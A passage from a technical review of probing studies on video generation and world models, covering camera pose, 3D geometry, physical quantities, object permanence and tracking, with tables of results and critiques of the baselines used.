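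Bahmani and colleagues conclude that the network estimates the camera's pose as part of its ordinary processing, but their results support this better for rotation than for translation. In the same paper, when the model generates video without camera instructions, its camera misses the paths in this dataset by about 0.19 in rotation and 0.59 in translation. The probe's rotation error is far smaller than that, but its translation error is only slightly smaller. This comparison is rough because the figures for generated video include errors from the tool that reconstructs the camera's path.

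In describing their probe, Bahmani and colleagues compare blocks and noise levels with each other, but not with a probe on the noisy latent. The early blocks can partly substitute for that baseline because their activations are still close to the input. The camera's path is harder to read from them than from the middle blocks.

*AC3D* also includes an analysis that weakens the idea that reading out the camera early in generation reveals hidden knowledge. Bahmani and colleagues generated 200 videos in 80 steps each, took the model's estimate of the finished video at each step, and measured how far its pixels move from frame to frame. Camera movement shows up mostly as slow, broad motion, which had reached about 84 per cent of its final strength after the first tenth of the run. Fast motion took much longer to form. So the model's estimate already shows most of the camera movement while the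 latent is still almost all noise.

A camera probe can also succeed by using a cue in the flat image, such as how far apart two objects appear. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) tests for this in eight frozen vision models, some of them generative, by reading out the direction from which the camera views a pair of objects. For seven of the eight models, linear readouts still worked at camera positions outside the training range, where decoders of the visible geometry failed. This is good evidence that the readouts follow the viewing direction itself. No one has reported this check for the *AC3D* probe.

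### Points, depth and pose in one test

In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared seven networks with the same test. They added noise to a real clip, ran the frozen video model for one step, and took the activations at four frames. They then trained a small transformer on these activations to predict each frame's point map (the 3D coordinates of every visible pixel, measured from the first frame's camera), depth map and camera pose. The labels came from running VGGT, a network that reconstructs 3D scenes from images, on all the frames of each clip.

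The reader has four attention blocks of its own, so it can relate frames to each other and work out some geometry by itself. Two control networks help show how much. DINOv2 is an image model that processes each frame separately, so any link between frames has to come from the reader. Fast3R was trained directly on 3D reconstruction, and its score indicates what a good result looks like.

The table gives results for CO3Dv2, which shows single objects from all sides, and DL3DV, which shows large, cluttered scenes. Point errors are multiplied by ten. The pose score is the share of frame pairs with the correct camera angle, averaged over tolerances up to 30 degrees.

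| Network | Objects: point error | Objects: depth error | Objects: pose | Scenes: point error | Scenes: depth error | Scenes: pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 0.209 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 0.231 | 0.569 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Aether | 0.501 | 0.249 | 0.571 | 1.566 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
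| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 0.643 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| Wan 2.1 (14B) | 0.284 | 0.151 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

Wan ranks second to Fast3R on objects and first on scenes, probably because Fast3R was trained on the object videos but not on the scenes. Wan's result is impressive because it was trained without 3D labels.

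Depth is weak evidence of anything specific to video, because single images are enough for decent depth estimates. DINOv2, which processes images separately, has lower depth errors than V-JEPA, CogVideoX and Aether on both datasets. The video models do better on point maps and pose, which depend on relating one view to another, but some of that advantage may come from extra footage. DINOv2's features come from only four frames, while a video model's activations at those frames also draw on the frames in between. The extra frames could matter a lot in cluttered scenes, where the four views sometimes barely overlap.

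Huang and colleagues report no score for the autoencoder latents or for a network with random weights, so their study ranks the networks but doesn't show how much each transformer adds to its input. The ranking looks solid, because the order stayed the same when they halved the reader's width and retested four of the networks on scenes. Going from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters cut Wan's point error by 23 per cent, but the 5-billion-parameter CogVideoX did slightly worse than the 2-billion one. Huang and colleagues suspect that training data matters more than size, since Wan's larger version also trained on additional high-quality video.

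For all the diffusion models, the best readouts came from middle layers with a little noise added. *Gen4U* (2026) got its best results at a similar noise level, 30 per cent, but from a later layer, 80 per cent of the way through the network. With the generator frozen, its depth estimates for indoor scenes were off by 7.5 per cent on average, compared with 8.4 per cent for an earlier result that also used frozen features.

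Other papers report weaker results. *Geometry Forcing* (2025) trained a depth reader on a frozen video diffusion model and found no meaningful geometry in its activations. *JOG3R* (2025) found some 3D structure in the frozen activations of OpenSora, and more after fine-tuning the generator on 3D reconstruction. These results need not contradict the Wan scores, because the papers used different generators and readers. Even within the table above, CogVideoX's point errors are about 1.7 times those of Wan. Some video models represent geometry much better than others, so a claim about video models in general would be too broad.

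### Speed and gravity in simulated clips

Kneifl and colleagues study physics rather than geometry, using three simulated scenarios: a ball rolling across a floor at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown through the air. Gravity in the throwing clips is between 0.14 and 0.26 metres per second squared, about 2 per cent of the Earth's, so that the ball stays in the air for the whole 3.4-second clip. The size, colour, speed and starting position of the balls vary between clips.

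The baseline is their probe applied to the noisy latent and the clean first-frame latent, with both latents averaged over the same tokens as the activations. The table gives R² at 50 per cent noise, averaged over ten blocks, with the baseline's R² in brackets.

| Quantity | Tokens | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | On the ball | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
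| Rolling speed | All | 0.78 (0.25) | 0.74 (0.18) | 0.64 (0.15) |
| Gravity | On the ball | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Gravity | All | 0.13 (0.06) | 0.23 (−0.07) | 0.17 (0.01) |
| Launch angle | On the ball | 0.95 (0.26) | 0.92 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.18) |
| Angle between colliding balls | On both balls | 0.54 (−0.05) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.03 (0.05) |
| Radius of the rolling ball | On the ball | 0.99 (0.31) | 0.97 (0.41) | 0.95 (0.58) |
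| Radius of the rolling ball | All | 0.98 (0.94) | 0.94 (0.74) | 0.96 (0.77) |

The transformer's lead on rolling speed and direction shrinks as the noise clears, because a linear probe can eventually read both from the clean latent. For gravity and launch angle, the lead is still between 0.40 and 0.69 in all three models at the cleanest level that Kneifl and colleagues tested. Wan and CogVideoX give their best readouts while the input is still very noisy, but Open-Sora's readouts improve only near the middle of the run.

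The radius scores show why this baseline can't support Kneifl and colleagues' claim that the transformer constructs the physical information during denoising. A ball's size is visible in the first frame, and the baseline includes that frame's clean latent. Yet for Wan, the baseline reaches only 0.31 on the ball's tokens, while the activations reach 0.99, a gap as large as the one for gravity. The disc of tokens grows with the ball, so the average latent inside it looks much the same for large and small balls. When the average covers all tokens, the ball's size does affect it, and the baseline rises to 0.94.

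Averaging causes a similar problem for gravity, because it discards the order of the latent frames, which a probe needs to infer gravity from how position changes over time. The activations are averaged too, but by then attention has already compared the frames, and each token can carry the result. The activations' lead therefore shows that the transformer makes a comparison the baseline can't, but not that gravity is hard to get from the latent. A method that located the ball in every latent frame and compared its positions might do well, but Kneifl and colleagues did not try one. Ghorbani got a clear plausibility signal from Wan's latent with a simple frame-to-frame comparison.

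### What the position of the ball gives away

At the highest noise level, the latent is 99 per cent noise and the baseline is at chance for every quantity. Kneifl and colleagues can still read the rolling ball's motion precisely from the activations. The first frame doesn't show speed or direction, so this information must come from another source.

The information may come from the remaining 1 per cent of the clip. A signal a hundred times weaker than the noise can't be detected in any single number, but averaging 10,000 numbers shrinks random noise a hundredfold. In Wan, the tokens on the ball cover more than 20,000 latent values over the clip. A network that has learned what moving balls look like could combine these values to detect the signal, which would be an achievement.

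The probe itself may also supply the information. Kneifl and colleagues use the simulator's record to place the disc of tokens on the ball in every frame, so the choice of tokens depends on the motion that the probe has to predict. Transformer activations usually contain some information about a token's position in the frame. If these do, the average over the disc reveals where the ball went, even if the network does not represent the ball's motion.

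The size of this leak can be estimated from the ranges Kneifl and colleagues sampled to make their clips. The balls start within 10 centimetres of the centre and roll at 3 to 12 centimetres a second for 3.4 seconds, so most end up well to one side. The disc's average horizontal position alone would predict the horizontal component of the ball's direction with an R² of about 0.65. Adding the starting position, which is visible in the first frame, would raise the R² to about 0.89.

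Kneifl and colleagues control for this by moving a second disc of the same size along the mirror image of the ball's path, where there is no ball. Its position carries as much information as the real disc's, so any extra score on the real disc must come from the ball's tokens. The mirrored disc kept some information about direction, which suggests that position does leak information, but the real disc scored substantially higher. When they fixed the second disc at its starting point, its score dropped sharply. These checks used 50 per cent noise. Without the same check at 99 per cent, the readouts from almost pure noise are hard to interpret.

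The probes that average over all tokens avoid this problem because they don't require placing a disc. They predict rolling speed with an R² of 0.64 to 0.78, against 0.15 to 0.25 for the baseline, which is the cleanest evidence in the study that the transformer makes motion easier to read. For gravity, their R² is at most 0.23.

### One latent frame and two moments of a collision

The ball covers only 1 to 2 per cent of the tokens, but for most single-ball quantities, reading those tokens works better than reading all of them. Reading only the token at the ball's centre lowers the average R² by just 0.04 to 0.09 compared with reading all the ball's tokens. Kneifl and colleagues describe the result as computed globally but stored locally, because speed and gravity depend on several frames but can be read from the tokens on the ball.

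To test this, they read each quantity from a single moment. Predictions from one video frame are no better than chance. One clean latent frame contains some information about speed because it combines about four video frames (CogVideoX combines eight in a token), but it predicts gravity with an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12. The network's activations at the same moment predict gravity with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81.

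Contrary to what Kneifl and colleagues argue, a single position of the ball does contain some information about gravity in their clips, because a ball under stronger gravity tends to be lower late in the clip. Given their ranges for launch speed, starting height and gravity, the ball's height predicts gravity with an R² of about 0.21 halfway through the clip and about 0.53 at the end. That could explain part of the lower scores, but not the score of 0.81. Wan and CogVideoX attend to the whole clip, so attention most plausibly collects the ball's positions from other frames.

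In the collision clips, each ball's speeds before and after contact are nearly independent (a correlation of 0.22). A probe reads each speed best from tokens of the same phase, but it can also read the later speed from tokens before the collision. On those tokens it reaches 80 per cent of its post-collision score in Wan, 57 per cent in CogVideoX and 51 per cent in Open-Sora. When it reads the earlier speed from tokens after the collision, it reaches 67, 51 and 10 per cent of its pre-collision score, respectively.

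The balls' speed after the collision can be read from tokens before it, which Kneifl and colleagues call anticipation. The network doesn't need to predict the bounce to do this, because the noisy input includes the frames after the collision and earlier tokens can get the speed from them. Researchers could test for prediction by replacing everything after the contact with pure noise and checking whether the later speed is still readable. The current result shows how widely the network spreads information across time.

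### New scenes

A probe that reads motion should still work when the scene changes. Kneifl and colleagues changed one thing at a time: the floor's pattern, the object (a soda can instead of a ball), the camera's viewpoint, or the number of colliding balls, from two to five.

Without any adjustment, the probes mostly fail. Of 57 tests on the ball's tokens, 26 gave a negative R², and the median R² was 0.16. But the predictions still rose and fell with the true values, with a median correlation of 0.896. For example, if three balls move at 4, 6 and 8 centimetres a second and the probe returns 10, 11 and 12, the correlation is perfect but R² is about −8.6. Doubling each prediction and subtracting 16 gives the correct speeds. Kneifl and colleagues make this kind of correction, using ten clips from the new scene to fit a single gain and offset while leaving the probe's direction unchanged.

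| Model | Median R², original scene | Median R², new scenes after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 0.981 | 0.876 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.842 | 0.295 |

The readouts from Wan and CogVideoX remain good, and the change of viewpoint lowers their scores most. Open-Sora's readouts fail despite respectable scores in the original scene, probably because its probe relied on features particular to that scene. Open-Sora's result is the clearest evidence against judging a model by held-out clips from a single setting, which most probing studies do.

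The transfer results don't rule out the leak from the disc's position. A new floor or a soda can doesn't change the path across the frame, so a probe that uses the path would still work, but it would do worse when the camera moves. The probes on all tokens avoid the leak, but they transferred only to the soda can, with a median R² of 0.773. Their R² fell below 0.1 with a new floor, a new viewpoint or more balls. This is unsurprising because the background dominates an average over the whole frame, but it leaves the strongest evidence for transfer dependent on the probes that use the discs.

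### What the finished frames already give

Outside models can recover nearly every quantity in these studies from finished frames, and they often supplied the labels. Chen and colleagues got depth from MiDaS, and Huang and colleagues got points, depth and pose from VGGT. Bahmani and colleagues used ParticleSfM, which reconstructs camera paths, to check the cameras in generated videos. Kneifl and colleagues used Mask R-CNN, which outlines objects in images, to tell which way a generated ball rolled. An early example is *Sora Generates Videos with Stunning Geometrical Consistency* (2024), which reconstructed 3D scenes from the output of three generators by matching points between frames. Videos from OpenAI's Sora gave far better reconstructions than those from Pika and Gen2, partly because they were longer.

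Speed and gravity take only a little more work. Suppose a tracker finds a thrown ball at heights of 0.85, 1.09 and 1.13 metres, one second apart. The ball rises by 0.24 metres and then by 0.04, so its upward speed drops by 0.20 metres per second each second, which is the strength of gravity. Both the tracker and the probe need the scale of the scene to give an answer in metres. The probe learned the scale from the simulator's labels and needed a correction in new scenes. A ball's mass also follows from its visible size, because Kneifl and colleagues gave all their balls the same density.

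A probe of the network's internal state may give the layout or the direction of motion while the latent is still mostly noise, long before there are frames to run a tracker on. This is useful for stopping a bad generation early, unless the model's own estimate at the same step is just as informative. Chen et al. took their readouts from images the model was generating. Bahmani et al., Huang et al. and Kneifl et al. fed finished clips into the network, so they measured what it extracts from existing footage, not what it represents about a video it has yet to generate.

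Reading the internal state could also reveal facts that the finished frames don't contain, but these experiments probe only for what a careful viewer could find in those frames. Huang and colleagues' point maps cover only visible pixels, and Kneifl and colleagues rejected any clip in which a colliding ball left the frame.

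## Whether a hidden object stays in the model's state

A ball hidden behind a box is a simple example of something the current frames don't show. If a video model keeps a lasting state, a readout of that state should still detect the ball after it disappears. Otherwise, the readout should lose the ball soon after it leaves view. Tests of finished videos, such as the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, can't distinguish the two, so Xie and Alanwar read the network's prediction for the hidden location. They tested V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and Cosmos-Predict1, but no diffusion model.

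### Two worlds that differ in one place

Xie and Alanwar froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor and checked what the predictor fills in where a ball should be. Their test, which they call a belief probe, has five steps:

1. Render a clip in which a ball moves along a row at constant speed. Halfway through, split the clip into two versions. In one the ball continues, and in the other it vanishes. The versions differ only after the split, and only in the band along the ball's path.
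2. Remove the tokens of that band from the split onwards and encode the rest. The remaining input is the same for both versions, so the only evidence about the ball is the half-second before the split.
3. Let the predictor fill in the missing tokens. Call the result ẑ.
4. Run the encoder on each complete version, which gives two sets of reference vectors for the same tokens, z_present and z_absent.
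5. Check which reference ẑ is closer to, at the place where the ball should be at that moment.

The signed distance e from the first section measures whether the prediction ẑ is closer to z_present or z_absent. It is the distance from ẑ to z_absent minus the distance from ẑ to z_present, divided by the distance between the two worlds. Each distance is a sum of absolute differences. If the prediction is 10 units from the absent world and 9 from the present one, and the two worlds are 10 units apart, e is 0.1. A scene counts as "present" if e is positive. P(present) is the share of 60 scenes that count as present, not a probability inside the model. Each time slot covers two frames, or 0.27 seconds.

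A model with no memory would probably score near 0 on this test, not 0.5, because it would fill the band with background, which is closer to the absent world. Xie and Alanwar therefore measured the floor and a simple alternative directly. In the never-rendered control, they hide the same band in a clip that never contained a ball. In the exit control, a ball on the same row leaves the frame just as the band disappears, so the ball was in the scene but should not be in the band. The copy-last-view baseline replaces the prediction with the encoder's vectors from the last moment before the band disappeared, which is what a model would output if it froze its last view.

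### How long the ball lasts

The table gives P(present) for the three sizes of the released V-JEPA 2 models, from ViT-L (the smallest) to ViT-g (the largest). In the still-ball scenes, the ball stops shortly before the band disappears.

| Ball and model | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 1.60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, ViT-L | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Moving, ViT-H | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
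| Moving, ViT-g | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| No ball, ViT-H (control for moving) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Still, ViT-H | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| No ball, ViT-H (control for still) | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three models lose the moving ball within one time slot. ViT-H scores 0.92 in the first slot, but it also scores 0.30 there when no ball ever existed, which makes the 0.92 less impressive. From half a second on, ViT-H keeps a still ball in 41 per cent of scenes on average, compared with 16 per cent for ViT-L and 13 per cent for ViT-g. Copying the last view would keep it in 97 to 98 per cent. The ball's size makes little difference.

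The predictor doesn't freeze a moving ball in place either. When Xie and Alanwar added a third reference world, with the ball stopped where it was last visible, from 0.8 seconds on ViT-H's predictions were still closest to the world without a ball in 60 to 97 per cent of cases.

In another test, the ball reappeared at the end of the clip, so the predictor's input showed it on both sides of the gap. Only the hidden slot next to the reappearance changed, with P(present) rising from 0.00 to 0.15. The predictor seems to fill a gap mostly from whatever is close to it in space and time.

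### A trace that loses the comparison

For ViT-H, P(present) drops from 0.92 in the first slot to 0.00 in the second, but the average e drops only from +0.014 to −0.030. With no ball in the clip, e in the second slot is −0.094. The prediction is therefore on the absent side of the midpoint, but much closer to it than if there had never been a ball. The difference holds in every later slot. P(present) doesn't show this difference because a prediction 45 per cent of the way from "absent" to "present" counts the same as one that hasn't moved at all.

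A small e can also come from errors that have nothing to do with the ball. Take a toy case with two numbers per token, where z_absent is (0, 0), z_present is (1, 1) and the prediction is (4, −2). The absolute differences add up to 6 for both worlds, so e is 0. But the errors of +3 and −3 relative to the present world cancel along the direction that separates the worlds. Xie and Alanwar therefore also measure how far along that direction the prediction lies:

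α = ⟨ẑ − z_absent, z_present − z_absent⟩ / ‖z_present − z_absent‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, and the vectors are averages over the tokens around the ball's expected position. α is 0 in the absent world and 1 in the present world. In the toy case, α = (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so the prediction contains the whole difference between the worlds even though e does not show it.

| ViT-H, time hidden | Prediction | No ball in the clip or box | Copy of last view |
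|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball, 0.53 s | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Moving ball, 2.93 s | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Still ball, 0.53 s | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Still ball, 2.93 s | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Ball in a closed box, 0.53 s | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Ball in a closed box, 2.93 s | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Half a second after a moving ball disappears, the prediction scores 0.29 above the floor and the copy scores 0.73 above it, so the prediction keeps about 40 per cent of what a copy would. The exit control scores about the same as the clips with no ball, so the trace is specific to a ball at this place. Xie and Alanwar leave open which of the two measures should be called permanence. They give priority to P(present) because it reflects what anyone using the predictor's output would get, and a robot relying on that output would treat the place as empty.

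### What the encoder has and the predictor leaves out

A linear probe on the encoder's tokens separates clips with a visible ball from clips without a ball every time, even when the ball's radius is only 4 pixels. The encoder therefore represents the ball when it is in view, but this result doesn't test whether the model remembers the ball once it is hidden.

The scenes with a box test this more directly. An opaque box closes over the ball, then moves along the row or stays where it is. For the full 3.5 seconds after the box closes, a linear probe on the encoder's tokens for the box identifies what is inside with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy. No frame in that period shows the ball, so this is good evidence that a video model's activations can hold information about a hidden object.

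This result is limited in two ways. The encoder processes all 32 frames together, so a token on the closed box can draw directly on earlier frames where the ball was visible. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that this isn't a state carried from one window to the next. They also don't specify which clips without a ball the probe had to distinguish from clips with one. If the clips without a ball never showed one, the probe could succeed by detecting that a ball had appeared somewhere in the scene.

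The predictor hardly uses this information. When a moving box opens after half a second, ViT-H's prediction for its interior counts as containing the ball in 5 per cent of scenes, and in at most 2 per cent after longer delays. For a stationary box, the figure is at most 17 per cent. To check whether the distance rule caused this result, Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output. It detected the ball in 2 per cent of scenes after half a second and in none after longer delays.

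A new probe, trained on the predictor's output, gave the opposite result. It distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from the control scenes, including those in which the ball left the frame, with at least 99 per cent accuracy at every delay. The hidden ball therefore makes some difference to the output, but this may only be because the visible frames differ in where the ball was last seen. The encoder's probe is a more demanding test because it detects the specific pattern that a ball at the hidden ball's location would produce.

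The encoder's success may also depend on the rendered scenes. Xie and Alanwar took footage of real hands and added a coin to the open palm. A probe detected the coin from the encoder's tokens with 75 to 89 per cent accuracy while the hand was open, but with only 56 to 59 per cent once it closed. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

### Hiding most of the frame

V-JEPA 2 is never trained on a task like this one. In training, each masked block covers the same part of the image throughout the clip, and the masks together hide about 90 per cent of the clip. The test hides only one band, from the split onwards.

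Xie and Alanwar made the test more like the training conditions in two stages. They first hid the block ahead of the ball in every frame and gave the model 2.1 seconds of the ball's approach. One slot after the ball entered the block, P(present) was 0.52 for ViT-H, 0.33 for ViT-g and 0.08 for ViT-L, and it soon fell further. They then also hid a random 90 per cent of everything outside the approach and the block. P(present) was still low after one slot for ViT-L (0.12) and ViT-g (0.18), but for ViT-H it now stayed between 0.87 and 1.00 for 1.1 seconds. In the control without a ball, it was 0.70 in the first slot and about 0.02 after that.

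Xie and Alanwar hypothesize that when most of the frame is visible, a predictor can fill a gap from the surrounding patches at the same instant, which show only background, and that when few such patches are left, ViT-H relies on the ball's earlier path. This fits the test in which the ball reappeared, but other results fit less well. ViT-g is larger than ViT-H but gained nothing. The predictors they trained further on rendered scenes, using V-JEPA's usual kind of mask, kept track of a hidden moving ball for up to 1.6 seconds, even with the rest of the frame visible.

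ViT-H can therefore keep track of a hidden ball, but only when most of the picture is missing. A robot's camera captures complete frames, so the worse result is probably closer to normal use.

### Pixels and tokens

VideoMAE predicts missing pixels, and its first test, which used a plain-coloured ball, gave false positives. A control in which the ball was never visible scored between 0.73 and 1.00. VideoMAE rescales the pixels of each patch by how much they vary, so any plain patch resembles a plain ball. When Xie and Alanwar switched to a chequered ball, the larger of the two model sizes reconstructed a ball with a radius of 32 pixels for about 0.3 seconds. It largely failed with smaller balls, and the base-size models retained almost nothing.

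Xie and Alanwar measure the difference between the log-likelihoods Cosmos-Predict1 assigns to a ball and to an empty interior when the box opens, then subtract the same difference for a control. The results are in nats (natural-log units), and each row covers 30 scenes.

| Box | Time hidden | Compared with a box that never held a ball | Compared with a ball that left the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
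| Still | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Still | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

A difference of 20.7 nats is a factor of about a billion, although large factors come easily when the score adds up many tokens. For the still box, the ball was favoured in 97 per cent of scenes after the shorter delay and in 87 per cent after the longer one. The moving box shows what the exit control is for. Against a box that never held a ball, Cosmos appears to remember the contents. Against scenes in which a ball left the frame, the advantage is gone, so the model had only raised the odds of a ball appearing somewhere. (Xie and Alanwar can't explain why the values turn negative.)

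The task is much easier when the box stays still, because the ball remains where it was last visible and a model can succeed by repeating what earlier frames showed there. When the box moves, the model has to infer that the ball moves with it and update the ball's position. Neither V-JEPA 2 nor Cosmos does this, which supports the view that video models keep a record of past appearances but don't update it while an object is out of view. Cosmos might do better at its training resolution, which is higher than the 256 by 256 pixels used in the test.

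### Training the expectation into a model

A short training run can change these results. Xie and Alanwar trained only ViT-H's predictor, for 3,000 steps, on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. P(present) for a ball in a box rose from at most 0.17 to 1.00 at every delay up to 2.93 seconds, whether the box was still or moving. The controls stayed at 0.02 or below. The perfect score isn't surprising, because the training and test scenes came from the same renderer. With natural video as the background, P(present) was still between 0.85 and 0.97.

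The training seems to have produced more of a fixed expectation than a record that responds to evidence. When Xie and Alanwar showed the end of the hidden-band clip with no ball in it, the retrained predictor still placed a ball in the gap, with P(present) between 0.65 and 1.00 up to 1.6 seconds. They trained another predictor on natural video with blocks hidden from a random moment to the end of the clip, and this one did adjust. It kept a hidden moving ball for 1.1 seconds when nothing contradicted it, but P(present) dropped to 0.05 by 0.8 seconds when the ending was empty. Even this predictor mostly placed a moving ball where it had last been visible, the same freezing that Lu and colleagues found in generated videos.

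The 3,000 steps also raised ViT-H's score on IntPhys, the benchmark of possible and impossible events, from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. To test whether the model improved because it had learned permanence, Xie and Alanwar trained three further versions on the same kind of scenes but without the masks over the box's interior. In the first, objects moved normally. In the second, nothing moved. In the third, every object jumped to a random position in every frame, so only the background persisted. IntPhys scores depend on how the prediction errors are combined, and the table gives scores using either the average error with two frames of context or the lowest error over several context lengths.

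| ViT-H after training on | IntPhys, two context frames (%) | IntPhys, lowest error (%) | Moving ball hidden 1.07 s | Ball in a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 84.2 | 70.0 | 0.03 | at most 0.17 |
| Scenes with masked boxes | 93.3 | 91.4 | – | 1.00 |
| Moving objects | 94.3 | 93.3 | 0.88 | at most 0.30 |
| Still objects | 93.8 | 90.6 | 0.18 | at most 0.30 |
| Jumping objects | 88.7 | 91.0 | 0.58 | at most 0.30 |

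The version that can't keep a ball in a box has the highest IntPhys score. With two context frames, the version trained on still objects scores almost as well as the one trained on jumping objects, yet it loses a moving ball far sooner. The order of these two versions also flips narrowly with the scoring rule. A higher benchmark score is therefore poor evidence of object permanence, at least for these models. The two-frame rule also has a weakness as a test of memory, because the predictor gets only two frames in each window. If an object is already behind a screen in both, the predictor has no evidence that it exists.

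The jumping objects also cast doubt on the belief probe. Training on them raised P(present) to 0.95 for a moving ball half a second after it disappeared, although a model can hardly learn that things persist from objects that never do. Familiarity with the look of the rendered scenes may be enough to produce this score, and Xie and Alanwar concede that their probe can't distinguish familiarity from learned persistence on this renderer. The box result is safer, since only the training with masked boxes produced it.

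A predictor trained on clips of real hands with and without a coin also learned a shortcut. It expected any hand that had held a coin to reveal one, even when someone had removed the coin before the hand closed. Xie and Alanwar fixed this by adding such clips and box scenes to the training data and by training the encoder too. The new models separated all three cases perfectly on eight held-out events, and nearly as well on four events from two people the models hadn't seen in training. Yet their IntPhys scores were 27 and 31 per cent, well below chance. The fine-tuned Cosmos3-Nano from the earlier section, which was trained on rendered clips of hidden objects, may have learned similar shortcuts, since its raters judged only finished videos.

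### Whether it is the same object

When a ball comes out from behind a box, it should be the same ball that went behind it. Research on object identity has dealt mostly with objects that stay in view. For example, Nam, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, studied how video diffusion models link a point in one frame to the same point in another.

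Nam and colleagues' method uses the query and key vectors that every token produces for attention. A token draws more heavily on another when the dot product of its query and the other's key is large. To follow a point on a ball, they take the query of the token at that point in the first frame, compare it with the keys of all tokens in a later frame, and pick the token with the largest dot product. If the query is (1, 2) and the keys are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the dot products are 2, 3 and 2, so the second token is the match.

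They ran this on videos that the models had generated themselves and used a separate tracker, CoTracker, to label where each point went. In CogVideoX-2B, the 20 best combinations of layer and denoising step all came from one of the 30 layers. Matching improved as the noise cleared, then got slightly worse near the end of denoising. On real footage from the DAVIS dataset, the 5-billion-parameter CogVideoX averaged 46.9 per cent over five distance thresholds, against 42.1 for DINOv2, an image model. DINOv2 was slightly ahead at the loosest threshold (16 pixels), so CogVideoX's advantage was in precision. A version of CogVideoX-2B fine-tuned to continue from a given image managed only 16.4, compared with 46.3 for the original. Many world models also start from a given image, so they may not match objects well either.

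Nam and colleagues count only points that CoTracker marked as visible, so their scores don't measure tracking through occlusion. The method couldn't easily handle occlusion, because it always returns the best match in a frame, even when the object isn't visible. Some layers also match a point with high confidence to the same position in every frame, whatever is there. A test with a ball that stops behind a box would have to rule this out, since a network could seem to track the ball while its layers were only matching positions.

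Similar objects that swap places are a harder test of identity, and the results are encouraging. In *Video Diffusion Models Excel at Tracking Similar-Looking Objects Without Supervision*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added noise to real or rendered clips, ran the video diffusion model I2VGen-XL once, and recorded features from a middle block. I2VGen-XL is a U-Net, an older design built around convolutions, not a transformer. The researchers labelled the objects in the first frame, then gave each pixel in later frames the label of the earlier pixels whose features were most similar.

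On 30 rendered clips of two identical balls that move independently, the predicted and true regions overlapped by 87.2 per cent. Most of the 17 other methods stayed near 50 per cent, which is what guessing gives, and the best reached 64.7. In real clips with similar-looking objects, the lead was smaller, at 65.1 against 59.8. In one example, two deer swap places and the features for each deer stay distinct.

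Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to motion. For the identical balls, the features worked best at a very high noise level, where almost nothing of an object's appearance is left. Nam and colleagues found the opposite trend with noise, but they tested transformers and measured exact point positions, which depend more on fine detail. Position could also explain part of the result. If the features encode where a token is, a slow ball's closest match in the previous frame will usually be itself, even if the network doesn't represent motion. The real deer are less open to this explanation, but they are only one example.

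None of the three test sets isolates objects that disappear completely. If two identical balls roll behind the same screen from opposite sides and come out again, a network can't tell which is which by their appearance or by following them from frame to frame. It would need to represent their motion behind the screen. No one seems to have run that test on a video diffusion transformer. The closest work is *Repurposing Video Diffusion Transformers for Cross-View Temporal Object Correspondence* (2026), which matches an object in one camera's video to the same object in another's. Matching one frame at a time fails when the object is missing or partly covered, and can pick out the wrong object. The paper proposes using context from several frames, which makes the matches more consistent over time. Because the model is trained for this task, the results don't show that it already had the ability.

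### Objects outside the camera's view

An object can also go out of sight because the camera turns away. In *Flow Equivariant World Models*, Lillemark, Huang and colleagues (2026) built FloWM, a model with an explicit memory for this case. The memory is a map of the floor around the agent, with a vector of features in each cell. When the agent turns or steps forward, the model rotates or shifts the map to compensate. It keeps five copies of the map, one for objects standing still and four that each shift one cell per step in a different direction. A block sliding to the right can therefore keep moving in memory while no frame shows it.

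Lillemark and colleagues compared FloWM with two diffusion models in simulated rooms of coloured blocks. DFoT attends to a sliding window of recent frames, and DFoT-SSM adds a recurrent memory. Even in rooms where no block moves, pixel error over 210 generated frames was 0.021 for DFoT and 0.008 for DFoT-SSM, against 0.0009 for FloWM. Both diffusion models struggled to stay consistent with blocks that had left their window, and in more detailed rooms they began to show objects that had never existed. FloWM's map accounts for most of its advantage. When the researchers removed the map's shifts and extra copies, FloWM's error rose to 0.016. They also probed the diffusion models for block positions, but these networks were trained on rooms of this kind, so the results are weak evidence about large generators such as Wan.

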